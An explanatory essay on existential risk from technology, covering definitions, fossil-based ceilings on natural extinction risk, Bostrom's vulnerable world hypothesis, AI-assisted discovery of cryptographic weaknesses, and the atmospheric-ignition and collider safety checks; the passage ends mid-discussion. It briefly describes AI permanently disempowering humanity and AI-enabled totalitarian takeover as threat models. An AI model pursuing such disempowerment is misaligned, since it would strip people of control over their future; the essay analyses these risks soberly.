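# Extinction risk from powerful technologies, and how to tell a survivable transition from a fatal one

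## What an existential catastrophe is, and why technology is the main suspect

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or an event that permanently destroys most of what humanity could have become. An existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe. Both terms belong to a small academic field that developed in the early 2000s, largely around philosophers at Oxford. Its members apply them to dangers as different as asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI).

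People feared the end of the world long before anyone studied existential risk, and they have predicted ruin from many inventions that humanity then survived. Anyone judging the next invention first needs to know what counts as an existential catastrophe. The term excludes some terrible disasters and includes some outcomes that kill nobody.

### The outcomes that count

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. He called those that are both global and terminal "existential", meaning that a bad outcome would either end the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) refined the wording, so that extinction had to be "premature" and the potential at stake was potential for "desirable" development. "Premature"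 is there because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the universe will eventually become unable to support life, and that should not count as a catastrophe in any sense that bears on decisions. "Desirable" has proved more problematic. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) dropped both words and defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

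Extinction is the easiest outcome to state, but definitions differ on whose extinction counts. Bostrom deliberately wrote "Earth-originating intelligent life" so that our species slowly changing into another would not count. Greaves allows that even replacement by artificial intelligence need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the replacements were intelligent and sentient, though few people would find that comforting. In plainer usage, the death of every human being is an existential catastrophe whatever comes after it.

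In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but neither they nor their descendants ever rebuild civilisation. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers for ever. Bostrom thinks one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, perhaps following a global nuclear war, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why they would not. He suggests a few possible reasons: the disaster might destroy a resource that recovery depends on, the human gene pool might degenerate irreversibly, or small groups might keep the knowledge of how to bring civilisation down and use it whenever civilisation returned.

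Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose for good any real influence over their future. Ord's heading is broader, "unrecoverable dystopia", and the example he gave Fitch was a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and can never be removed. AI could disempower humans in a different way. Ord observed that chimpanzees are clever but still live at the mercy of humans. In a podcast interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *#72*, he argued that humans control their own destiny because of their intelligence and their ability to work together, and that they may give up that control by building something more intelligent. Disempowerment need not be cruel. A chimpanzee in a well-run reserve may live comfortably, but it has no say in whether the reserve stays open. Whether comfortable disempowerment would destroy most of humanity's potential depends on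 what one values.

A global catastrophe, by contrast, is a disaster that does grave damage worldwide but from which recovery may be possible. The standard case is the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, according to figures given by Wiblin and colleagues. The survivors kept their farming, towns and learning, and Europe's population eventually grew past its old level. Cremer and Kemp (2024) note in *Democratising Risk* that most definitions of a global catastrophe include the plague. Such definitions tend to require a large loss of life, for instance a tenth of the world's people. Bostrom called disasters of this class "mere ripples" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, though he granted that they were tragic for those they struck. Permanence, rather than the death toll, separates an existential catastrophe from a global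 one. The diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas wiped out some peoples and may have killed as much as 90 per cent of the local population, but the human species survived.

Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone understands human society well enough to tell in advance which global catastrophes would be existential. They argue that nobody knows whether a single global catastrophe could change the whole course of history, and that a disaster that is recoverable on its own may leave the world less able to withstand the next. This is a fair reason not to treat "merely" global catastrophes as a separate and lesser subject. The distinction is still valid, because recovering is different from never recovering, even if an observer at the time cannot tell which will happen.

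A technological transition is the arrival of a powerful technology together with the period in which the world adjusts to it. The transition is survivable if humanity comes out with its long-run prospects largely intact, even if a global catastrophe happens on the way. It is fatal if it ends in extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent disempowerment, so a transition can be fatal without anybody dying. Except in the case of extinction, calling a transition fatal involves predicting that the damage will last. Greaves imagines someone speaking shortly after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover that looks certain to last. That person would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but could turn out to be wrong if the regime fell.

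Dangers also differ in how they relate to time. A state risk continues for as long as the world stays in a given condition. For example, unless somebody deflects asteroids, the chance that one of a given size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance of a hit by 2029, because the exposure is longer. A transition risk is a one-time danger that comes with the arrival of a technology. The clearest example may be the arrival of AI more capable than people, where the danger comes from making the change and does not generally grow with the number of years the change takes. Both examples appear in the EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk*, which credits the distinction to Bostrom. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) builds the same contrast into a model, in which state risk depends on the level of technology and transition risk depends on the speed of its development.

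### What the length of human history rules out

Humanity has been exposed to nature's state risks for as long as it has existed, and its survival is evidence about how large they are. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this evidence to put a ceiling on the yearly chance that natural causes kill everyone. Survival time reflects all natural hazards, including those nobody has thought of, which would be left out if one added up the probabilities of the known hazards.

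Their method is short. Suppose the yearly rate of extinction, μ, has stayed constant. The probability that a species survives for at least *t* years is then e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. One can now try out different values of μ and ask how probable so long a run would have been under each. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat any higher rate as all but impossible. At 1 in 87,000 a year the chance is one in ten, and they hold with modest confidence that the true rate is lower than that. A longer track record gives a tighter ceiling:

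| Track record | Yearly rate at which such a run has a one-in-a-million chance | Yearly rate at which it has a one-in-ten chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (Ethiopian fossils) | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| 315,000 years (Moroccan fossils) | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

An annual risk of 1 in 14,000 comes to about 0.7 per cent over a century, and an annual risk of 1 in 870,000 comes to about 1 in 8,700. Ord gave a rougher version of the argument in his interview with Wiblin and Koehler. Our species has lasted some 2,000 centuries. If it had faced a 1 per cent risk of extinction in each of them, its chance of surviving this long would have been about one in 540 million.

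These figures are ceilings, and the true rate may be a good deal lower. The one-in-ten column does not mean that the true rate has a 90 per cent probability of being below the ceiling, because that conclusion would also require a view, formed before looking at the fossils, about which rates were plausible. The bottom row deserves more caution than the others because *Homo* is a genus, and several of its species died out along the way. Its two million years of survival are evidence about the risk of losing the whole genus, which is lower than the risk of losing a single species.

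Other records also suggest that the natural risk of extinction is low. The highest estimate of mammalian extinction that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collect is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. That is far below both ceilings for *Homo sapiens*, though slightly above the tightest ceiling for the genus. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once every six million years. The fossil record holds 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested for an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can examine the evidence, and concluded that it probably distorts their result very little.

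None of this applies to new inventions, because the calculation assumes that the danger has stayed constant or fallen over the whole 200,000 years. The danger from nuclear weapons began only in 1945. If we put the 81 years since the first atomic bomb into the same formula, the one-in-ten ceiling rises to about 2.8 per cent a year, which is too high to be reassuring. A technology that does not yet exist has no track record, so the formula cannot rule out any level of risk from it.

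Some hazards are partly natural and partly technological. Modern travel could spread a natural disease that would once have died out in one region, and a government could mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Humanity's long record of surviving natural hazards still helps a little here. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that if natural disease now carries a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of extinction, modern conditions must have multiplied the ancient risk at least 14 times, and perhaps 870 times. Most of the danger would then come from modern conditions.

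If natural risk is low, any sizeable extinction risk this century must come almost entirely from things our ancestors never faced. That does not show that the risk is sizeable, but a rough calculation by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggests it might be. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in that single year was more than four times their most conservative ceiling on natural risk. The one in a thousand is a supposition and Kennedy's odds were a politician's guess, so the calculation proves little. Still, even a fairly small extinction risk from nuclear weapons would exceed the risk from all asteroids and volcanoes combined.

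More generally, Bostrom argues that as people gain power over the world, the possible consequences of their actions grow, whether or not they intend them. *The precipice* adds that humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom. Ord told Fitch that the benefits of technology as a whole have far exceeded its everyday risks, but he worries about the rare and very severe outcome. Modern technology has not existed for enough generations to show what its once-a-century disasters look like, and a good record on everyday harms is weak evidence about them.

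### Contested values in the definition

Some philosophers think extinction is far worse than a disaster that leaves even a few survivors. The best-known argument for this, which Bostrom quotes, is Derek Parfit's. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for perhaps another billion. The surviving 1 per cent could rebuild, whereas extinction would end that whole future. Bostrom estimates that a billion people living at a time, for a billion years, would amount to at least 10^16 lives. The argument depends on counting the absence of those lives as a loss. Greaves explains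 that this follows naturally if the goodness of a history is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. It is much less clear on "person-affecting" views, which ask whether an outcome is better or worse for particular people, because people who never exist can't be deprived of anything.

Cremer and Kemp object that commitments of this sort are built into the definition of existential risk. Their best evidence is Bostrom's 2013 classification, which includes "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. By this classification, a society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just like one that died in a nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people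 would find this odd. They trace the classification to three beliefs: that there is great value in moving beyond the human form, that one should maximise total well-being, and that effects on the distant future can outweigh the claims of the present. They doubt that many people hold all three. In one survey they cite, under a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of views that includes the second belief.

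Ord's definition doesn't mention technological maturity, but Cremer and Kemp think this only shifts the difficulty to defining humanity's potential. Identifying threats to that potential requires knowing what it is, and Ord would leave that question to a long collective reflection after the dangers have passed. Meanwhile, somebody's values are already shaping the advice. Their example is AI, which Ord ranks as the largest risk of the coming century. He recommends research into making advanced AI safe, but someone else with the same fears might have recommended not building it. Cremer and Kemp would rather study what could kill everyone separately from which futures are worth having.

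Bostrom concedes part of this. He says the concept is partly evaluative, because calling a technologically mature future "flawed" requires a standard of value. He says extinction and stagnation are different, since they can be defined in purely descriptive terms. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about stagnation, because classing it as a catastrophe is still a value judgement.

A better reply in the case of extinction is that it matters on most moral views. It would kill everyone now alive, and people can object to that without any theory about future people. Bostrom adds that extinction would frustrate what most people want, that people have a duty to hand on what earlier generations left, and that humanity's future may be, as the philosopher Robert Adams suggests, a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Cremer and Kemp accept that there is "a strong case" for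 concern about extinction under different theories of value. But Greaves notes that views which give strong priority to preventing suffering may not count extinction as bad, and that some writers would welcome an early end to humanity for the sake of other animals. She thinks even those writers would probably regard a permanent worldwide tyranny as a catastrophe.

The reply only partly supports Parfit's view. Someone who opposes extinction only because of the deaths will think a war that kills 99 per cent of people is almost as bad, and will judge a technology that threatens such a war almost as harshly. Counting permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe requires a separate premise, either that having a say over their future is good for people or that they cannot keep the other things they value without it. Either is much easier to accept than the premise needed to count a peaceful, low-technology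 future as a catastrophe.

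## The argument that some invention could destroy its inventors

Humanity's long survival limits how high the risk from nature can be, but not the risk from future inventions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. European ships and weapons ruined civilisations in the Americas, but they were not black balls, because they did not destroy the civilisation that invented them. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, not careful policy. People cannot un-invent things, so if the urn holds a black ball and research continues, somebody will eventually draw it.

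### A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery

Bostrom illustrates a black ball by changing one fact about physics. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. A bomb that uses one turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

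He then asks what a government could do about it. It might ban nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories, but some of the banned physicists would work out why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Confiscating the materials would not be much easier, because civilisation needs metal and old glass would lie around for a long time. Once the method was widely known, some people would build bombs out of hatred, for extortion or out of curiosity.

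In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, give up glass and electricity, and live under constant police surveillance. In the pessimistic version, order breaks down and factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more. Even then, the survivors might remember how to build one, which would threaten any later civilisation that learned to make glass and generate current. Humanity escaped these outcomes because physics happens to make nuclear bombs difficult to build, which nobody knew in advance.

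### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has by then moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Today 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. Devastation on this scale would be a global catastrophe, but not necessarily an existential one. Bostrom chose this threshold because he wanted to know when a disaster would be bad enough to justify drastic countermeasures.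 He mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, but the paper is mostly about the weaker one.

The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is, and it has three features. States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime. No world authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

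### Four types of vulnerability

In a Type-1 vulnerability, a weapon is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause devastation. Easy nukes are the standard example. How easy the weapon must be depends on how much harm one use does. If five semi-skilled people could build a single small nuclear bomb in a year, terrorism would become much worse, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a germ that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

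A Type-2a vulnerability arises when a few powerful actors, usually states, have strong reasons to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both Cold War superpowers could be fairly sure of hitting back after a surprise nuclear attack, partly because missile submarines were so hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have destroyed the other and survived fairly well. Fear alone could then have started a war neither side wanted. Bostrom sees a similar danger in a race to build superintelligent AI, where the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

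In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each do a little damage because they have an incentive to, and the damage adds up. The example is a "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so the same emissions would heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. No driver or factory owner could cause this alone, and none of them would need to intend harm.

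A Type-0 vulnerability is an accident in which a technology carries a hidden risk and responsible people go ahead after ordinary checks because they wrongly believe it will do more good than harm. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" until the planet is gone. He considers the chance of this negligible and uses it only as a clear example. If rivalry had pushed the experimenters to accept a risk they knew about, he would class the case as Type-2a, since better coordination could have prevented it.

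### Why the number of people able to act matters

Suppose that *N* actors each have an independent chance *p* of carrying out a devastating attack in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Nine states with a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent each give a total of about 0.9 per cent. A million people who are each a thousand times less likely to act than one of those states give about 63 per cent. The individual chances in this table are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any others:

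| Able to act | Yearly chance for each | Chance of at least one attack in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 states | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| 1,000 people | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 people | 1 in a million | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 million people | 1 in a million | 63% | over 99.9% |

A technology can therefore become much more dangerous without becoming more destructive, because more people learn to use it. Nine may also be too low a count of those who could launch nuclear weapons. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, who says that the United States delegated launch authority several levels down the chain of command for much of the Cold War. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases.

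Real actors are not independent, however. One state's attack provokes another's, and a famous atrocity inspires imitators, so attacks would tend to cluster. There would be more years without attacks than the formula implies, and the worst years would be worse. Most people who want to cause mass destruction would also fail, so *p* has to be the chance that an actor both tries and succeeds. For a weapon that is easy to make, *p* is unlikely to be zero, since al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

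Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to do such things, would cut Type-1 risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how powerful the next weapon will be, so devastation might take one attacker or many thousands. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the original number would have been enough and half that number would not. If the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning five powers of ten, that is true in about 6 per cent of cases.

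Good intentions do not solve the problem either. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous result. Every member wants what is best and acts if they estimate that the step would do more good than harm. The unilateralist's curse is that the most optimistic member then decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the more likely that member is to have made a serious mistake.

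In their model the step has a true value of −1, and each person's estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone wrongly judges the step worthwhile about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50 per cent with four people and about 82 per cent with ten. The hydrogen bomb may be a real case. Until the late 1970s perhaps four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than spreading the knowledge would.

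Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They could hold a vote or insist on a larger expected benefit before going ahead. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not support this, and cites the philosophers' own admission that it is unclear whether such a rule would have done good in the past. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse does not afflict agents as such, because those who know they are fallible can allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues agree, and this is right in theory, but it generally requires some idea of how many others are in the same position. The mavericks' past successes are weak evidence about actions such as publishing a weapon design, which nobody can reverse, whereas a society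 can usually recover from a mistaken theory.

### Keeping a dangerous discovery secret

Szilard tried to persuade other physicists not to publish work on chain reactions, and had some success. Few colleagues would have a reason to stay silent unless he explained the danger, but explaining it would spread the idea he wanted to contain. Other physicists were also reaching the idea independently. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised from his own work that a chain reaction was possible, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and colleagues, set off Britain's atomic bomb project.

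AI companies met a version of this dilemma in 2026, over the cryptography that protects online banking and private messages. In July the AI company Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude had helped find. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one against HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. According to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), however, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced on 2 December that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use.

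Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and its rival OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

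Accounts differ on what the government asked of the companies. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, recounts a *New York Times* report that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause, though it was unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement.

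*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), argues against slowing discovery but supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived many attempts to break it, and she sees no reason to assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

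Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her view that others could too. The general idea was also already public: *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) had warned in September that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption. But the fear of theft favors a pause. If a rival would otherwise take years to find an attack, stealing the laboratories' research would let it find one sooner. Even a short delay can then give people valuable time to replace the vulnerable systems. Whether a pause helps therefore depends on how much attackers rely on the laboratories' work, which outsiders cannot judge from what the companies have published.

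The cryptographers were still much better placed than Szilard would have been if nuclear weapons had been easy to make, because they had a defence to offer. A bank can change its encryption without learning how the attack works, so the authorities could urge everyone to act and still keep the methods secret. The change takes time, though. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the deadline for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Secrecy can help in the meantime, and VandeHei reports that this secret held for months. Bostrom generally regards censorship as a stopgap, but he notes that the public record is a biased guide to how often it works, because successfully kept secrets may never appear there.

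### Whether the urn holds a black ball

The urn picture makes disaster seem more certain than it is. If every draw carries the same independent 1 per cent chance of a black ball, the chance of having drawn one is 63 per cent after 100 draws and over 99 per cent after 500. But inventions are connected, and some protect against others. Suppose growing protection cuts the chance by a tenth with each draw, from 1 per cent to 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. The total risk then stays below 10 per cent however long people go on inventing. Nobody knows which sequence is closer to the truth, and inventions that help attackers could make the chance rise instead.

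Bostrom accepts that the simple urn is misleading. He suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colour, and tying some of them together with elastic bands, so that one discovery pulls others along. He also says that vulnerabilities can open and close. For example, the danger from easy nukes would end if somebody found an affordable way to stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. Much then depends on the order in which inventions arrive and on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to do harm with a technology compared with protecting against it. If no defence is possible, however, the world stays vulnerable for as long as people know how to make the weapon.

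A more basic limit is that the argument shows only that a black ball is possible. Nuclear weapons could have been easy to build, as in the easy nukes example, but we can't infer from this how many undiscovered technologies are that dangerous. Some writers have looked for evidence in the apparent absence of alien civilisations, which might mean that civilisations tend to destroy themselves. Nielsen (2023) opens his notes on the hypothesis with the astronomer Carl Sagan's 1978 reply that such despair was "quite premature". Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. That seems right, but calling a particular technology a black ball still requires evidence about that technology.

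Devastation would not necessarily lead to extinction. Attacks with easily made nuclear weapons would be partly self-limiting, because they would stop once society was too damaged to supply the parts. Many people might still be alive then and might eventually rebuild. A contagious disease has no such limit, because it can keep spreading without help from its makers.

### Surveillance as a remedy and as a danger

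Bostrom thinks that stopping all invention would be unrealistic and ruinous, and that selective restraint mostly delays the danger. He concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require both extremely effective policing within states and a global authority able to control those states.

He deliberately makes the policing sound unpleasant. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around their neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police. If this cost $140 per person each year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world economic output. Such a system might catch someone building a bomb at home. It would do little to stop a government from launching a first strike, and might make war worse, because states with more control over their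 people can tax, conscript and spread propaganda more effectively. The world would therefore need global governance as well. That faces the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most reluctant state can block any treaty that requires every state's consent.

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a clear threat before building a surveillance system, because the system would take years to set up and the warning might come only days ahead. He therefore considers building it early and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", available to any later ruler.

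The obvious objection is that a system of global surveillance and governance could itself cause an existential catastrophe, because a regime that sees everything and has no foreign rivals might never fall. Harsh policing could also enlarge the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization if they could, by giving more people a reason to hate the existing order. Bostrom grants much of this, and says that political progress might end permanently if a pernicious ideology captured a world government. He replies that the hypothesis gives only a "pro tanto" reason for surveillance and global governance, one that other reasons may outweigh, and he explicitly leaves the overall balance unsettled. He adds that independent bodies could share control of the system so that none could use it alone, and that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in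 panic.

That reply is fair, but his low threshold for devastation weakens the case. Humanity might recover from most disasters that kill 15 per cent of people, but it might not recover from the tyranny. Suppose, for illustration, that surveillance removed a 5 per cent chance of devastation and created a 2 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. It would lower the total existential risk only if more than two in five of the devastations it prevented would have been unrecoverable. Bostrom does not estimate any of these quantities. Narrower measures are easier to justify. Background checks on people who work in certain biological laboratories, which he also recommends, cover far fewer dangers but do not give anyone the means to rule the world.

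## Checking whether the feared mechanism is physically possible

Anyone who claims that a technology could end the world should be able to name a process that would do it, and the first thing to check is whether that process is physically possible. Physicists have had to check this for their own experiments, asking during the Second World War whether an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, and from 1999 whether particle colliders could destroy the planet. They answered no both times, but the two answers rest on different kinds of evidence, and some of the published arguments contained mistakes.

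### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss the design of atomic bombs. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that air is mostly nitrogen and that two nitrogen nuclei release a lot of energy if they fuse. A bomb might heat the air enough to start this fusion, which would heat the air next to it, and so on until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the idea seriously enough to travel to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, in person. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, tells Horgan that he worked through the problem in the meantime and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

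Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller calculation in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. Their report, LA-602, remained classified until 1973, according to Philip Ball in Nautilus. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. The region gains energy from fusing nitrogen. It loses energy because the hot nuclei heat the electrons around them, and fast electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. The report's "safety factor" is the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy gain, and if it is above one, the fire goes out.

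Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the energy that fusion would release. In the more pessimistic of their two calculations, they assumed that every collision between nuclei produced a reaction and that every reaction released as much energy as they thought plausible. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. But they worried because the safety factor shrank as the air got hotter, falling to about 1.6 at a little over 10 million electronvolts, which is more than 100 billion degrees.

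No bomb could have heated enough air to the temperature at which the margin was only 1.6. In a small hot region, the fast particles would escape before they could heat anything, so the fire would have to start in a ball of air about 57 metres in radius. Heating that much air to 10 million electronvolts would take the complete fission of roughly 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that at most 1 per cent of it would. The first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. If a fire did start, it would begin to die out after a few hundred metres, because the escaping radiation would hit hot electrons and carry off more of their energy.

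The three physicists concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but admitted that the air might conceivably burn in a more complicated way they had not analysed. Because their argument was complex and had little experimental support, they called further work "highly desirable". Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, did some of that work in 1979 and found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. They calculated that a bomb could ignite an ocean only if the water held twenty times its real share of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb had a yield of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times that of the largest one ever exploded.

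### The odds that Compton is supposed to have accepted

In a popular version of this story, the physicists calculated a small chance of destroying the world and went ahead anyway. This version comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck about a conversation with Compton. According to the passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than "approximately three in one million", but the calculated figure was "slightly less". Horgan reports odds of slightly less than one in three million, which is nine times smaller. This is probably a slip, since Buck wrote three in a million.

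No known calculation supports either figure. LA-602 compares energies and does not mention a probability of catastrophe. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no way to derive one from it. When the story resurfaced in the 1970s, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In 2000 Kent asked him about the figure through an intermediary, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

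Ball wonders how much of Buck's interview took place, since many of the quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably did give her the figure, because he never corrected it. If so, the figure is evidence of how much risk Compton would have accepted to win the war, not of how dangerous the bomb was.

### Cosmic rays as a natural experiment

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. After public alarm, the laboratory's director asked four physicists to examine the possible disasters. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. The collisions might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. They might trigger vacuum decay, a drop of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread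 at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or they might make a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter rich in particles called strange quarks, that converted every nucleus it absorbed into more of itself.

Jaffe and colleagues spent most of their effort on strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter. For strangelets to cause a disaster, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and the lumps would have to last long enough to do harm. The collider would also have to be able to make them, and they would have to be negatively charged, since positively charged ones would repel nuclei. They considered each condition unlikely.

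They also had evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. Some of these particles are heavy nuclei. Iron nuclei have struck iron in the Moon's surface about 10^28 times with at least the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator, and the Moon has survived. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. The comparison was even stronger for vacuum decay, because about 10^47 collisions like RHIC's had already happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions by those 10^47 gives a chance of no more than 2 × 10^−36 that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay.

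The comparison with the Moon is imperfect, however. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving at great speed. In a collider, two beams meet head on, and the products can be almost at rest. A strangelet might therefore break up as it passed through the Moon, but survive in a laboratory if it was moving slowly when it formed.

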